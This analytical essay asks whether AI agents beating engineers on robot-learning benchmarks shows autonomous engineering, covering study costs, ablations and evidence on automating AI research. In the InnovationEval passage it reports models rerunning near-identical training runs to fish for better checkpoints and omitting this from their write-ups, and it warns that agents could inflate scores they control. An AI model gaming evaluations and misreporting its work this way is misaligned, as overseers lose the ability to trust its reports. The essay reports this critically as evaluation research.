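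Even an unlimited number of agent runs would reduce the uncertainty only from 15 points to about 12.5, because the rest comes from sampling 32 engineers.

The smallest detectable gap is 15 points for these eight tasks. To draw conclusions about similar tasks, the organisers also have to account for an agent suiting some tasks better than others. If the true gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the smallest detectable gap grows to about 29. Spreading the same engineers and agent runs over 16 tasks would lower it to about 22, without making the comparison on the chosen tasks less precise. Adding tasks therefore helps more than adding engineers per task, although each new task takes time to prepare.

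The prices below are assumptions, but they show where the money would go in the eight-task version.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 256 hours at $150 | $38,400 |
| GPUs for development and testing | Up to 1,152 hours at $3 | $3,500 |
| Model use | 64 runs at $100 | $6,400 |
| Preparation, pilot and supervision | 300 hours at $100 | $30,000 |
| Total | | About $78,000 |

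### Cheaper comparisons

A $78,000 baseline would be too expensive for many research groups. They can save most of the engineers' pay by testing one engineer per task instead of four, with four agent runs per task. The eight engineers would cost $9,600, and the study could detect a gap of about 28 points on the tasks it tested. That would be enough to check an 88-point lead like the one on the peg task, but not a 10-point lead like Gemini's when the six ManiSkill entries are excluded.

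A group could also test human engineers only on the tasks where the existing reference looks doubtful. Those six entries cover four tasks: pushing a cube, pulling a cube, standing a peg upright and inserting a peg. Giving an engineer a day on each task, with the same training limits as the agents, would cost about $4,800 in wages. Four results couldn't establish what engineers in general can do, but they could quickly show whether the published code was easy to fix. The four tasks also account for more than half of Gemini's 20-point lead over the reference.

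The organisers can also reuse the human results if they freeze the tasks and keep the test scenes secret. They then pay only for the new agent runs when they compare a new model with the same engineers. The baseline will slowly go out of date as engineers get better tools, so the organisers need to date it and occasionally repeat it.

Time on physical robots is the hardest part of the study to reduce. All 96 development runs would take 768 robot-hours, or 12 eight-hour days on a fleet the size of ENPIRE's, not counting final testing. Running the full study in simulation and repeating two of the tasks on hardware would cut that to three days.

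## What a win would show about autonomous engineering

Suppose a laboratory matched the budgets, hid the test scenes, and found that an agent beat a group of experienced engineers. Many readers would conclude that AI can now do a robotics engineer's job. That conclusion depends on several steps:

1. The agent's policies succeed more often than the engineers' policies.
2. The agent's own work caused the difference.
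3. The tasks are typical of engineering work.
4. The agent would do as well on a task that nobody had prepared for it.
5. The agent is therefore an autonomous engineer.

A fair study would establish the claim about success rates, at least for the tasks and success rule it used. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no score leaves out dangerous failures and the amount of data a policy needed. The behaviour people prefer may also score lower, as with Eureka's running humanoid. The organisers could address much of this by adding force and speed limits to the success rule, but the other steps towards a claim about autonomous engineering are harder to establish.

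### Whether the agent's own work caused the win

In RoboCoach-Bench, the models' single drafts averaged 39.1%, compared with 73.0% for the full RoboCoach harness and 60.2% for the published code. No model's single drafts beat the published code's average, though Claude Opus 4.5's came close at 57.7%. A draft that crashes counts as zero, so part of the harness's 34-point gain over single drafts comes from ordinary debugging.

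Lei and colleagues also removed parts of the harness, using Claude Opus 4.5 on the four RoboTwin tasks.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 61% |
| Without training curves and other numerical signals | 57% |
| Without videos of the robot | 56% |
| Without branching search (going back to an earlier version or starting over) | 52% |
| Without error messages and other text output | 50% |
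| Single draft, no feedback | 47% |

The four drops add up to 29 points, about twice the 14 points the full system gains over a single draft. The parts evidently depend on each other, so nobody can divide the credit among them. With 100 episodes per task, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 3 points, so the two smallest drops could be due to chance.

How much credit an agent deserves for a win depends more on whether its harness supplies evidence or answers than on whether people designed the harness. People designed the RoboCoach harness and decided that each draft would get a 10-episode trial before a full training job, that a second model would describe the videos, and that a separate "feedback agent" would choose which version to build on. But human engineers also use debuggers and experiment trackers, and have colleagues who tell them to drop an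 idea, and we still call the result their work. RoboCoach mostly supplies evidence, although its written specifications include some advice about the physics of the task.

A good control would give an ordinary automatic search over training settings the same starting code and computing budget as the agent. If that search also beat the engineers, the language model's skill wouldn't be needed to explain the agent's win.

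### Why an automatic success rule suits agents

An automatic success rule lets an agent work without anyone judging its results. The agent can discard changes that don't help and tell when it has reached the goal. Suppose it has 100 ideas, of which 5 would improve the policy. With a perfect test, it would keep only those 5. If it relied on a judge who is right 80% of the time, it would keep 4 of them and 19 of the 95 useless ones, so only 17% of the changes it kept would help. Success rates are noisy too, but running more episodes reduces the noise.

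Benchmarks often use this kind of task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark designers often choose tasks they can grade easily, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. An agent may therefore be better at such tasks than at engineering in general.

Much robotics work has no such rule. An engineer has to wait six months to learn whether a gripper lasts that long in a dusty warehouse. Nurses decide whether they will accept a robot that hands them instruments, and an engineer who picks one of two robot arms for a factory may never learn how the other would have performed. Even when the goal is clear, somebody has to build a way to detect success on a physical robot, as people and agents did together for ENPIRE.

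Still, tasks with a success rule are a real part of the job, since engineers do spend days revising code and waiting for training runs. There is also evidence that agents can do engineering without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, although the research was poor. The benchmark tasks look fairly typical of an engineer's coding and training work, but much less typical of the rest of the job.

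### What people usually supply

The table lists the main inputs that people have supplied in these studies.

| Input | In the studies | What an engineer may have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Researchers chose the tasks | Find out what the client needs, and whether it takes a robot |
| Simulator | Ready-made in most studies | Build one and find out where it is wrong |
| Success rule | Usually part of the simulator | Agree with the user on what counts as success |
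| Data | In one RoboCoach test on physical robots, 300 simulated demonstrations and 30 real ones | Decide what to record, and record it |
| Starting code | Working code for 21 RoboCoach-Bench tasks and a template for 11 | Choose a method and a library |
| Hints | Advice on the task in RoboCoach's specifications | Read, ask around, or learn from failures |
| Safety limits | ENPIRE's limits on force and movement, in place before the agents began training | Judge what could break or hurt someone |
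| Decision to stop | 50 successes in a row in ENPIRE; a nine-hour deadline in some RoboCoach tests | Decide whether the policy is good enough or the project is hopeless |

Lei and colleagues say that RoboCoach assumes a well-formed specification, a fixed evaluation and limits on what the agent can edit, and that robots in real use face far more uncertainty. The losses under unseen disturbances in RLE-Bench show what can happen when the preparation doesn't match the test.

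It makes sense to treat an agent's autonomy as a matter of degree and to state which inputs it received. Human engineers also rarely start from nothing. Often a manager has picked the problem, the company has already bought a simulator, and a predecessor has left some code. Few engineers would count as autonomous if that meant working without such inputs.

Even with the same inputs, engineers and agents differ in how they can respond to a faulty task. An engineer who notices that the simulator's friction is wrong, or that the success rule passes a peg the gripper is still holding, can ask for a correction. Benchmarks usually forbid agents to change the success rule, to prevent cheating. Such benchmarks give no credit for finding faults in the task, which is one of the more valuable things an engineer does.

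### A step, a loop and a job

Lei and colleagues propose a roadmap with four levels, according to what the agent develops:

1. One component of a fixed training pipeline, such as the reward or the domain randomisation.
2. A single policy for a fixed task.
3. Foundation models (large general-purpose networks) that work across different robots and tasks, in more open environments.
4. General robot systems that the agent also deploys and maintains in the open world.

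RoboCoach places Eureka and DrEureka at level 1 and itself at level 2, and states that it doesn't demonstrate the higher levels. That seems right. Eureka automates one step, writing the reward, whereas RoboCoach automates a loop in which the agent also inspects the result and decides what to change next. By the same standard, ENPIRE also belongs at level 2, though its loop runs on physical robots. A job contains many such loops, and it also involves deciding which of them are worth running and taking responsibility for what the robot does afterwards.

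The roadmap has a weakness as a measure of autonomy because its levels rise with the size of what the agent builds. An agent that trains a level-3 foundation model from a supplied dataset, recipe and score could make fewer decisions of its own than someone who designs a simple gripper for a new product.

Han and colleagues have their own scale for grading evidence that a robot system improves itself, and they keep human involvement separate from it. Their top grade requires a system to revise its learning procedure, keep the revision, and then learn more with it than with the old procedure, given the same starting policy and resources. RoboCoach wasn't built to meet that standard. Its memory holds the history of attempts at a task, and Lei and colleagues list transferring memory between tasks as future work. In ENPIRE, written lessons from pin insertion helped agents seat a graphics card,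 which is a step in that direction.

### Tuning and invention

Lei and colleagues describe one run in which RoboCoach worked on a diffusion policy, a network that produces movements by gradually refining random noise. The agent turned on two memory-saving techniques to make room for a larger network, then enlarged the network and had it plan further ahead. It changed how the learning rate varied during training, added altered copies of the camera images, and smoothed the robot's actions. It also fixed bugs in the code that validates the policy and saves checkpoints.

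Lei and colleagues argue that this is more than AutoML, the automatic search over a predefined list of settings. They have a point, since such a search would not repair a faulty validation script, but the changes they list are all familiar to practitioners. They also concede that on simpler reinforcement-learning tasks some of the gain may come from conventional code repair, reward shaping or tuning. The validation fixes also need checking, because a change to validation code can raise a measured score without improving the policy.

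The use of known techniques would hardly weaken a win as evidence that agents can do engineering work. Most human engineering also consists of picking a known technique and getting it to work, and many engineers would fail a test that required novelty. It would matter more if the win were taken as evidence that agents will soon discover new methods, because an agent that only combines published techniques should eventually run out of useful ones on a given task.

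### Direct evidence from AI research

In InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI directly tested whether models could invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (summarised in Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The standard for comparison was SDPO, a recently published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had no prior exposure to the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

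Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's produced 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it slowed training. At equal training time, and counting only the legitimate part of the method, the figure was 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which Claude Fable 5 said was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out. A robot-learning agent that controls its own evaluations could inflate its score the same way, which is another reason for organisers to do the final scoring themselves.

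Agents also had trouble implementing an existing idea. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but they still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad experiments. So agents can fail to make a known technique run properly on a harder problem, even though they do this well on many robot tasks.

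The human reference is hard to match, though, because SDPO is a published method that Epoch chose knowing it had succeeded. Most human teams given 3,000 GPU-hours to find a better training method would probably not find one as good as SDPO.

Kirgis and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each research question, plus GPU credits, and asked the original authors to review the two resulting papers. These reviewers rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on the same questions themselves.

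But the agents finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of time doesn't explain the failure. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. A second agent, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. In a robot benchmark, the success rule and deadline largely determine when a result is good enough and when to start again, so few of those decisions are left to the agent.

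Models score higher on everyday research work, and their scores are rising fast. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. In November, Hong (2026) reported averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt.

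OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without further help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the 46% isn't a share of all research, and the rise since March could partly reflect a change in what they delegate.

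OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. People and agents divide the work in much the same way in the robot-learning studies.

Agents can speed up research a good deal under that arrangement. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which drew on internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant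 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, that measurement is also getting harder in general.

### Whether robot results should change a forecast

A win on robot-learning tasks should only slightly raise one's estimate of how close AI research is to being automated. Agents already do well on tasks that are scored automatically, so a win would be likely whether or not that automation is close.

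Take someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will largely automate AI research within a few years. She puts the chance of a robot-learning win at 90% if that is going to happen and 75% if it isn't. After seeing the win, she should raise her estimate to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 23%

These probabilities are made up, but any two that are close together would give a small update. The direct evidence from AI laboratories should count for much more.

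The best argument for a larger update from a win is that robot learning tests breadth. An agent has to work out how a line of code leads to an arm knocking an object over, which few software tasks require. But the training code is ordinary machine-learning code, the kind models have seen a lot of.

Slow physical trials weaken the inference from AI research to robotics. If an agent does a share f of a project's work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

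1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the work an agent can't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If robot trials take 60% of a project's time and an agent does everything else 100 times faster, the whole project goes about 1.7 times faster. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, apply the same law to AI research, where limited computing power or the need for real-world data could slow overall progress. More robots help, but ENPIRE's fleet didn't speed up the work in proportion to its size.

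They also weaken the inference from robotics to AI research. An agent may make slow progress with a physical arm because of resets and worn parts, which don't exist in a training run on a server. The person in the example might put the chance of failure on physical robots at 50% if automated AI research is coming and 60% if it isn't. A failure would then lower her estimate that it is coming only from 20% to 17%.

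A win on a physical robot with very few trials would be more informative, because the agent couldn't succeed by trying everything and would have to choose its experiments well. AI researchers need the same skill for their largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat many times. ENPIRE's pin-insertion run, with 86 ideas in about three hours, didn't test that skill much.

### Two readings of a win

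Wins on robot-learning tasks can be read as an early sign of general engineering ability. Without feedback, Claude Opus 4.5's single drafts came within 3 points of the published code's average, so trial and error can't fully explain the wins. RoboCoach's changes ranged from the network to the validation code. Agents have also improved policies in several simulators and on physical robots, and in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment they handled the engineering in projects that had no automatic score.

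The other reading of a win is that agents are searching a well-prepared problem. Branching search contributed 9 points in the RoboTwin test, and the biggest wins in RoboCoach-Bench came on tasks where a decent first draft was enough. The agents also had a success rule that somebody else had written. They did badly when they had to decide for themselves what a good result was, as in the two research projects.

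The readings overlap, because a search works well only if a person or model proposes sensible changes. The evidence so far fits an agent that is good at proposing and testing changes but much less reliable at judging whether it is working on the right problem.

A few additions to a fair study could further distinguish between interpretations of a win. The organisers could cut the number of training runs from twenty to three, which should hurt an agent that depends on search much more than one with good judgement. They could plant a fault, such as a simulator with the wrong friction, and see who reports it. They could also state the goal in a customer's words, with no score, and ask engineers to judge the finished robots without knowing who built them. If the agent still won, the result would directly support the claim that it can work without a prepared task.
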